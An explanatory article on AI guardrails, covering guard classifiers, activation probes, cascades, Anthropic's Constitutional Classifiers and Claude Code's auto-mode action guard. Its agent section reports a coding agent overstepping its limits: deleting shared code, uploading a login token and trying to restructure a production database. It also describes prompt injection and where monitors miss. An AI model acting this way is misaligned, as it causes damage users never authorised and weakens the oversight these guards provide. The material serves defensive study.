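# AI guardrails: using AI systems to protect people from risks created by AI

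## What is an AI guardrail, and why have one AI system watch another?

An AI guardrail is a technical control that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block them, change them or pass them to a person. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, coding assistants and other products built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. Guardrails operate after training, while the product is in use. Some are a few lines of ordinary code, such as a limit on the size of a payment. Others use a second AI model to judge the inputs, outputs or actions. That second model is the *guard*, the AI system it watches is the *guarded system*, and the written rules on what to block or allow are the *policy*.

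*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. This definition fits systems that produce text. For systems that also take actions, *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes guardrails as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block, rewrite or escalate it before it runs. The timing matters because a sent email can't be recalled, and a bank transfer often can't be either.

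### One request through a chatbot

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send email and move money for its user. Suppose the user asks it to pay a plumber's invoice and tell the plumber it has been paid. Before the model receives the request, a guardrail can check whether it breaks the policy, for instance by asking for help with fraud. This request is harmless, so it passes. The model then drafts a reply, which a guardrail can check for abuse or another customer's account number before the user sees it. Finally, the assistant proposes a transfer and an email, and a guardrail can check both before either goes out. An AI system that carries out a task by taking actions like these is called an *agent*.

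Ray gives the assistant three rules. The first sets a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, and the second forbids sending anything more once the user withdraws permission. Ordinary code can enforce both exactly, since it only has to add up amounts or look up whether the permission still stands. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. Checking the address is easy, but a program can't tell that "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" is private without working out what it means, because the sentence has no name or number in it. Ray argues that only a fallible judge can do this.

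That judge is usually a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into classes, in this case harmful and harmless. It computes a *score*, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the item breaks the policy, and the guardrail blocks or flags whatever scores above a *threshold* that somebody has chosen. A harmful item that gets through is a *miss*. A harmless item that the guard blocks or flags is a *false alarm*. The two error rates have different denominators:

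- miss rate = misses ÷ all harmful items
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless items

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, an email that scores 0.6 now goes out. That corrects a mistake if the email was harmless, but lets a leak through if it wasn't. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better classifier or more information for the classifier to use.

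### Training, access limits and human review

Developers also train models to behave well, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide further training. Unlike this training, a guardrail works from outside the model without changing it. Dong and colleagues point out that this makes guardrails suitable for models whose inner workings are closed to the company using them. They also concede that the roles of the model and the guardrail can't always be clearly separated.

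Limiting access means deciding who may use a model, or which tools and data it can reach. An assistant with no payment tool cannot pay the wrong person, however poor its judgement, but it also cannot make payments the user wants. Human review means that a person makes the decision. Guardrails often refer doubtful cases to a person, but this works less well if approval fatigue leads the person to approve requests without reading them.

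Large developers use several of these together. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Only the classifiers are guardrails in the sense above. Such layering is usually called defence-in-depth, a term the International AI Safety Report (2025) also uses. When one safeguard fails, another may still work. This benefit depends on the safeguards failing on different cases, and it is lost in a common-mode failure, when one cause makes two of them fail on the same case.

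### Why people and word lists are not enough

A person could do the guard's job on any single message, often better than an AI, but there are too many messages for people to check. If a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and each takes one minute to review, a reviewer working an eight-hour shift without breaks can read 480. The company would need about 2,080 reviewers working every day to read everything once. Human review would also be too slow, because users expect a reply within seconds and an agent may take dozens of actions in the time a reviewer needs to understand one.

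Lists of forbidden words solved the speed problem long ago, but they can't take meaning into account. A filter that blocks "kill" stops a gardener asking how to kill weeds but lets through a threat phrased as a polite remark about where someone's children go to school. Adding words to the list blocks more threats, but also more harmless messages. A guard built on a language model can use the whole sentence and the conversation around it, which is the main reason to use AI for this job. However, the checker is then a learned system with errors of its own, which engineers had spent decades trying to avoid.

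### From simple checkers to AI guardians

The idea of a monitor in safety engineering is older than language models, and it came with a strict condition that the monitor should be simpler than the system it monitors. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, described combining a high-performance control system with a high-assurance one to get the features of the first and the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008).

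Sha illustrates the principle with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. An engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that she can prove correct. She runs the fast program through a small verified component that lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. When the fast program finishes, the component checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is therefore always correct, whatever is inside the fast program. Sha adds that the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program.

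It is unusually easy to check whether a list is sorted. With an aircraft or a robot, Sha notes, there may be no way to determine whether a command is *correct*, but there may still be a way to determine whether the machine would remain stable after carrying it out. The system can then reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without knowing whether they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one could keep it stable.

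Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller that can halt the machine or take over, and a monitor that switches control between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this design to systems that run on deep learning. Engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

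A gate of this kind is attractive for AI because new models arrive far too often for anyone to recertify the whole system each time. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes language-model planners behind such a gate. It calls the promise "separation", meaning that the argument for the system's safety should rest on the gate, so that a company can retrain or replace the model without redoing the argument. But the same draft warns that nobody has stated precisely when this promise holds, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions it depends on.

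The promise is even harder to keep when a guard has to judge meaning. Sha's checker deserved trust because someone had proved it correct, but nobody can prove that a classifier recognises every private sentence in an email. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking changes that AI agents try to make to cloud computing systems, rightly limits strict enforcement to the admission procedure. The judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic. Language-model guards therefore share the layout of the Simplex architecture but lack its proof, so we have to measure whether they work.

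The people who proposed using AI to monitor AI thought that simple checkers and human inspectors would both fall short. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) suggested that robust AI systems may need a higher-level process that continually observes a system's actions, compares them with the designer's intentions, and intervenes or raises an alert. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed the idea further. They divided AI into operational systems, which do the work, and oversight systems, which they named "AI Guardians".

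They gave three reasons why people could not oversee AI systems unaided. AI systems keep learning after launch and may drift from their instructions, they are opaque even to their programmers, and they make many decisions on their own. The first reason is weaker today, at least for language models, because most do not retrain themselves while in use. However, developers often replace one model with another, which creates a similar problem. The other two reasons look stronger now than they did in 2016.

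Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, consider a bank accused of refusing loans to Black applicants whose credit scores were as good as those of white applicants it accepted. The bank had ordered that its software use neither race nor any stand-in for it, such as a postcode. The court needs to know whether someone at the bank ignored that order or the program found its own stand-in for race in the data, because the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The Etzionis think no human expert could find out by reading the program, so they propose an "interrogator", an AI system that examines the lending system after the fact. They also propose auditors, enforcers that would warn a repeatedly hacked contractor and then alert its clients, and "ethics bots" that would infer a person's moral preferences from that person's own records.

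Most of these work after the event. The one closest to a present-day guardrail is the "monitor" in a self-driving car, which continuously checks the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles.

The Etzionis anticipated the objection that a guardian would have to be smarter than the system it oversees. They replied that it only has to be capable enough not to be outwitted, and compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring it protects. This comparison makes the guardian's task look easier than it is, because a breaker responds to one physical quantity, while text can be reworded to get past an AI guardian. To oversee the guardians themselves, the Etzionis wanted people to have final authority and every system to have an off switch. They described their work as a research agenda and did not build a guardian.

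Language models made this kind of guardrail practical for text. Dong and colleagues survey early examples, including Llama Guard, a small language model that Meta retrained to classify both a user's messages and a chatbot's answers by category of harm. Users can rewrite the categories to suit their own policy. Dong and colleagues note that Llama Guard's reliability isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how well the model understands the categories.

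### The argument over the word

Some people who work with AI think the comparison to a steel road barrier makes AI guardrails sound too dependable. *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), by staff at the digital agency dxw, gives the case against the term, which is that a steel barrier is fairly predictable and people can usually see where it has failed. When an AI guardrail misses something, there may be no visible sign.

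The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper, raises the question of whether the idea of guardrails is too simple, and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control the risks of AI. One long-established tool of that kind is the hierarchy of controls, which ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from the strongest to the weakest. The usual version, from occupational safety, has five levels. Applied to the risk that the assistant above pays a fraudster, they come out roughly like this:

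1. **Elimination**: leave out the payment tool.
2. **Substitution**: swap it for a less dangerous tool that can pay only recipients the user has already saved.
3. **Engineering controls**: cap the amounts in code, and have a guard check each transfer.
4. **Administrative controls**: require a person to approve large payments, and train that person.
5. **Personal protective equipment**: give the account holder something to limit the damage, such as an instant alert and a way to freeze the account.

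In the hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety, a guardrail sits in the middle as an engineering control, below eliminating the hazard and substituting something safer. Under this ranking, a designer has to explain why those two stronger options won't do before choosing a guardrail, a step that is easy to skip when people talk only about "guardrails". The ranking overrates AI guards a little, because engineering controls are ranked on the basis that they work whether or not anyone is paying attention, and a guard with a substantial miss rate works only some of the time.

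Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, object instead to using the word "guardrail" for law. A regulatory guardrail, in their account, is a fixed rule that bans a practice or prescribes a design. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for regulators to know which rules to set. For example, if a rule bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate through postcodes. They prefer a "leash", or management-based regulation, in which the law requires each firm to identify its own risks, write and follow procedures to control them, keep records and perhaps submit to audits. They cite lower toxic emissions and fewer foodborne illnesses where governments have required such planning. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from industries whose hazards are much better understood than those of AI.

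Coglianese and Crum do not oppose guardrails as software. They write that a firm on a leash would presumably install some, and that a narrow fixed rule can be used alongside the leash, such as a duty for chatbots to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. But they insist that a person must hold the leash. One of their own examples shows how hard that is. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not worked out what she was, and the human driver, who was supposed to take over in such a case, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. The Etzionis would have put a second AI system in the car to watch the first.

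## How does a guard judge what a chatbot is asked and what it answers?

The simplest text guard is a program that blocks any message matching a list of forbidden words or patterns. Lists work well for things with a fixed form, such as a sixteen-digit card number, and checking them takes very little computation. But matching words doesn't account for meaning, so a list that contains "bomb" blocks the harmless question "How do I make a bath bomb?"

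A trained classifier gives a score instead of checking a list. To build one, a developer usually takes a small language model and trains it further on examples of the task, which is called *fine-tuning*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of items as safe or unsafe under a written policy and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. These classifiers can be very small. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems for supervising language models, includes two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard that have 22 million and 86 million *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large chatbots have many billions.

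OpenAI points out that the classifier in this method is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from the labels, so changing a rule means training it again. It can also infer the wrong rule. To prevent this, the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that their guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. That pair doesn't help with the bath bomb. If anything, it teaches the classifier to treat "bomb" as a sign of danger, and the developer needs another pair to correct that.

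### Language models as guards

Meta's Llama Guard is a large language model, and bath bombs appear often enough in such a model's general training data that it is unlikely to confuse them with explosives. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call puts the user's message, and optionally the chatbot's reply, into a template that lists 14 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to the abuse of tools that run code. The model generates text like any chatbot, but it has learned to produce only "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates. Version 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

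Qwen3Guard works in much the same way, with nine categories and a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Operators can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). When the guard checks a reply, it also reports whether the chatbot refused the request. This helps operators because a harmful request that the chatbot refused needs no further action.

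These guards need more hardware than a small classifier. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), most current ones have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take seconds to produce a verdict on an ordinary processor, so in practice they run on graphics chips. Llama Guard 4 is larger, and the smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters.

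The other weakness is that a single list of categories doesn't suit every application. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity research and harmful on a mental-health platform. Rewriting Llama Guard's categories helps only to the extent that the model can apply the new ones correctly.

In late 2026, researchers still use guards of this type as baselines. *UniGuard* (October 2026) compares its own guard with Qwen3Guard and the 2024 model Llama Guard 3. *TRACE* (2026) also covers NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which can both use either built-in or user-defined categories. This makes the distinction between fixed lists and custom policies less sharp than it was.

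OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content against a policy written by the operator, rather than a fixed list of categories, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating, try it on real posts, read the reasoning where the verdict looks wrong, and reword the policy the same afternoon. This approach suits new kinds of harm for which nobody has collected examples yet. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes another guard that takes its rules from the user and explains any violation it finds.

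OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the tool's reasoning takes time and computing power. For some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute on an internal version called Safety Reasoner. Vague policies can also cause errors. For example, "No weapons advice" doesn't specify whether kitchen knives count as weapons, and the guard has no labelled examples to clarify this.

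An operator can also give the policy to a general chatbot instead of a specially trained model. *BELLS-O* tests several chatbots in this role, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This requires no training, but the operator has to pay for a large model to reread every conversation.

Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026 with 3 billion parameters, keeps the written policy but drops the reasoning. The operator phrases the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this message ask for help making a weapon?" A language model gives every possible next word a raw number, called a *logit*, before turning these numbers into probabilities. Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no":

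score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the bath-bomb question produces a logit of 1 for "yes" and 4 for "no", the score is about 0.05. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model. The operator can set a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, but gets no explanation of the judgment.

### Checking an answer against its sources

None of these guards would catch a false answer that is polite and sounds harmless. To catch one, a guard can compare the answer with a document instead of a policy. Many company chatbots retrieve relevant documents and then write an answer based on them, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A guard can split the answer into separate claims and check whether the documents support each one. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this idea to entities, such as the names in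 an answer.

Suppose a shop's returns policy allows 30 days and its chatbot tells a customer he has 60. The guard marks the claim as unsupported, and the shop avoids a dispute. But the guard only checks whether the answer agrees with the policy document. If the shop cut the period to 14 days last week and forgot to update the document, an answer of "30 days" passes. A true statement that is missing from the document produces a false alarm. The check also depends on the retrieval step having found the right document.

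### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it. A guard that waits for the complete answer must either delay the whole answer or judge it after the user has seen it. A *streaming* guard checks the answer at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. In *FreoStream* (2026), the guard takes in the user's message and all the tokens so far, including the newest, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The system continues the answer if it is safe and blocks the rest if it is unsafe.

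In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a streaming guard to predict from each partial answer whether the full answer would be harmful. The guard can't see the rest of the answer, and one that begins "A bomb" may continue with "calorimeter, which measures the heat of combustion". *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging such fragments produces unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms. It instead checks each finished sentence while the chatbot writes the next one and displays only sentences that have passed, so the user sees the answer slightly later. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) still judges partial text but trains the guard to forecast harm later in the answer, and it reports a small improvement over Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

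A guard can also recognise harm correctly but too late. Sharma and colleagues cut off a set of harmful answers at the point where their guard would have stopped them, and checked what a user would already have seen. In about 1.2% of all attempts in that test, the visible part was harmful by itself. They also found that, in an earlier trial, a fault in the software around the guard let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had flagged the answer.

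### Linear probes

All the guards above process the text from scratch, although the guarded model has just processed the same text itself. A *probe* reuses that work. As a language model handles a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe takes this list, *h*, and computes:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and *b* is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), converts any number *z* into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a toy model with activations 2, −1 and 0.5, weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and a constant of −1 has a total of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, which gives a score of 0.52. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations, and training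 on labelled conversations sets the weights and the constant.

Probes are attractive because they need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

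Training a probe to judge partial answers takes some care because each label applies to a whole conversation. "How do I make a" is equally harmless whether the next word is "cake" or "bomb", so a simple training method would push the probe's score on those shared words towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight that grows with the probe's estimate of harm, so that harmless openings hardly count and a confident false alarm counts heavily. They also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, which keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer. Each change reduced the probe's misses, and using both worked best.

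Probes have limits that text guards don't have. They need access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so the developer has to train a new probe whenever the model changes. Probes therefore lack the "separation" between guard and model that makes Simplex-style gates attractive.

Long inputs also make probes less accurate. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on much longer ones. A simple linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 99% of harmful requests in long prompts, because thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few that mattered. Taking the highest point of a moving average instead cut the misses to under 2%,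 but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to nearly 14%, because with so many tokens, one stretch is likely to score high by chance. A more elaborate probe, which takes the highest of many short weighted averages, missed slightly more, about 3%, but raised false alarms on only about 1% of the long harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked well, but took 22 times the resources. Google DeepMind has since put probes based on these findings into the public version of Gemini.

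### Cascades

A cheap guard and an accurate one can share the work. In a *cascade*, the cheap guard screens everything and passes only suspicious items to the costlier one. If the cheap guard costs c1 per exchange, the costlier one costs c2, and e is the share of traffic passed on, then:

expected cost per exchange = c1 + e·c2

In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first guard used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c2 set to 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second guard on everything. The first guard accounts for 77% of that total, so even if it passed on no exchanges, the total would fall by less than a quarter. To save more, they had to reduce the compute used for screening.

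A probe brings c1 close to zero. With 5.5% of traffic passed on, compute drops to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure, which agrees with the reported saving.

In a cascade, a guard that needs little compute checks each message first and passes the ones it flags to a better guard. Developers set the first guard's threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage, because a false alarm only leads to a second check that the user doesn't notice, while a harmful message that the first guard misses never reaches the second.

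Designs differ in which cases the first guard passes to the second. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the topic, harmful or not, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Content scoring below the lower one is treated as harmless, content above the upper one is treated as harmful, and only cases in between go to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. This suggests that the probe and the language model make partly different mistakes, since adding the weaker probe would not otherwise reduce errors.

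### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about a guardrail that combines these parts. It is meant only to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The guardrail is based on a *constitution*, a list of plain-language rules that describes what to block and what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry. Anthropic uses a language model to write training examples from these rules.

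The 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues had two guards, both fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. One checked the user's message and the other checked the answer as it appeared. The strictness of the threshold mattered a great deal. An early prototype, built to be hard to defeat, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. After Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless topics and recalibrated the thresholds, a version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the running cost by 23.7%.

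Checking messages and answers separately has a drawback. "He usually leaves by the back door at six" is a helpful reply to someone delivering a parcel and a frightening one to give a stalker. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which assesses the user's message first and then evaluates each part of the answer together with that message. It cost 50% more to run than their version of the older pair. They brought the cost down first with a cascade and newer models, and then with a probe. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, an exchange goes through these steps:

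1. While Sonnet 4.5 generates an answer, a linear probe scores its activations.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. This was the case for about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the exchange goes to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which produces a score of its own.
4. The system combines the two: final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. Both numbers are logits, the values before the sigmoid.
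5. If the final score is too high, the system refuses.

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, just on the harmless side if the threshold is zero. If the classifier had given −2, the result would have been on the harmful side. Combining two guards' scores makes an *ensemble*, which helps most when the guards make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers were with each other. This lowers the risk of a common-mode failure but doesn't remove it, because both guards were trained on the same kind of data.

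*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's own summary, reports an extra computing cost of about 1% for the new system, compared with 23.7% for the old one, and a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38%. These figures measure different things. The 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices per token, relative to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1% is relative to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model, so the same guard would add a smaller percentage.

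The refusal figures are even harder to compare. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded Claude, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month-long *shadow deployment* from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system judged live traffic but did not act on its verdicts. Anthropic's summary instead describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. The difference is small if nearly every query is harmless, and under either definition false alarms made up no more than 0.05% of the traffic.

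A fairer comparison comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who rebuilt the older design and measured it alongside the newer ones:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate guards for message and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

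The final system does use far less computing power than the older design, about a twenty-ninth as much, although some of that saving comes from newer models and better engineering rather than from the probe. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, much less than the 87% given in Anthropic's summary, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions. These differences in refusal rates are uncertain because the systems did not all guard the same Claude model or see the same traffic.

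An average over all users also doesn't show which users get the most false alarms. A chemistry student will run into this guardrail far more often than someone asking for a recipe. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

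### After the verdict

A guard only produces a verdict, and someone has to decide what happens next. When the guard flags a problem, the obvious response is to refuse, either by replacing the answer with a short message or by cutting it off midway. This is the safest choice when the guard is right, but a mistaken refusal annoys users more than any other response would.

Having the chatbot rewrite its answer is a gentler option. In an example from *DynaGuard*, the guard found that the first sentence of GPT-4.1-mini's draft broke one of the user's rules. It sent back an explanation, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote a new draft that followed the rules. Rewriting takes extra time and works only if the system has held back the first draft. A warning next to the answer is quicker and may suit cases that Qwen3Guard would label "controversial".

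The operator can also let the answer through and log it for later review. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and it can still step in if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. A false alarm then doesn't affect the user, so the operator can set a lower threshold for logging than for refusing. But logging does little good if the harm is immediate.

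Finally, a guard can pass the case to a person. Whether this is practical depends on how many cases it passes on. In the earlier example, a chatbot has a million conversations a day and each reviewer can read 480 of them. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, the probe would send 55,000 conversations a day to the second stage, enough to occupy about 115 reviewers. The final system would flag 500 a day, slightly more than one reviewer can read.

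## How does a guard check an AI agent's actions, and does it do better than a person?

A guard can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, because the answer is all the chatbot produces. An agent also takes actions, which can do damage even when every message it writes is polite and accurate. Coding agents, the best-studied example, read files, edit code and run commands on a programmer's computer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the finished code. The damage can also extend beyond the user, as it did in 2026 when agents broke into outside organisations' systems.

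Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents that the company logged with its coding agent, Claude Code. In separate incidents, the agent deleted code from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a production database, which a live service depends on. Anthropic calls this behaviour *overeager* because the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. Other dangerous actions come from mistakes about what a command will affect, or from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic also lists models with goals of their own as a possible cause, but wrote in early 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

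### Approval fatigue

The obvious safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action, which Claude Code did by default until August 2026. Users approved 93% of these requests when Anthropic introduced auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 97% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. However, people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

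Asking developers what they do gives better evidence. Of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as accessing the internet or running destructive commands, without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, against 43% of the others). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on reviewing because of time pressure, tiredness and too much information.

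Some users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules to approve certain commands. Many of these rules allow any code written in the programming language Python, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

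Paying attention doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user had too little information because the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that script.

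### "Clean up old branches"

Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a guard. In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its incident log, a user types "clean up old branches" and leaves the agent to do it. *Branches* are alternative versions of a project. Some exist only on the programmer's own computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues.

The agent might first search the project's files for notes on which branches are still in use. Auto mode allows this without review, since reading and searching can't change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later.

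Nearly everything else goes to the guard, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. At launch the guard was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from written instructions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive excuse might lead it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, because these may contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans the results for such instructions before the agent reads them. This protection leaves the guard with less information. For example, if the agent proposes to delete a branch that the user never named, the guard can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

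The agent now lists the branches on the shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. The guard first does a fast check, answering yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it allows the command, the command runs.

Here the fast check flags the deletion, so the guard reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the command against more than twenty rules on what to block, then a short list of exceptions, then the user's request. Deleting shared branches is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the local ones. Under its instructions, the guard treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it blocks the command.

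The agent receives the denial, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. If the guard was wrong, the agent usually has to make just one more attempt. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands over to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

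Agents can also delegate parts of a job to other agents, known as *subagents*. A subagent gets its orders from the main agent, but in the subagent's session those orders look like a user's request, so everything the subagent does would seem authorised to the guard. Auto mode therefore checks the orders when the main agent gives them, and reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the main agent.

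### The first tests

Anthropic tested the guard on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions, which employees had denied at the time or found afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, for example by sending private code to an untrusted server.

| Test set | Kind of error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
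|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in any cascade, the reasoned check reviews only the actions that the fast check has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't reduce the number of misses, and may add to it. On 10,000 harmless actions, it would cut the false alarms from 850 to 40, a drop of about 95%. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the fast check had rightly flagged, and about 4% of the leaks. Most developers would accept these extra misses, because the fast check alone would needlessly stop the agent about once in every 12 harmless actions.

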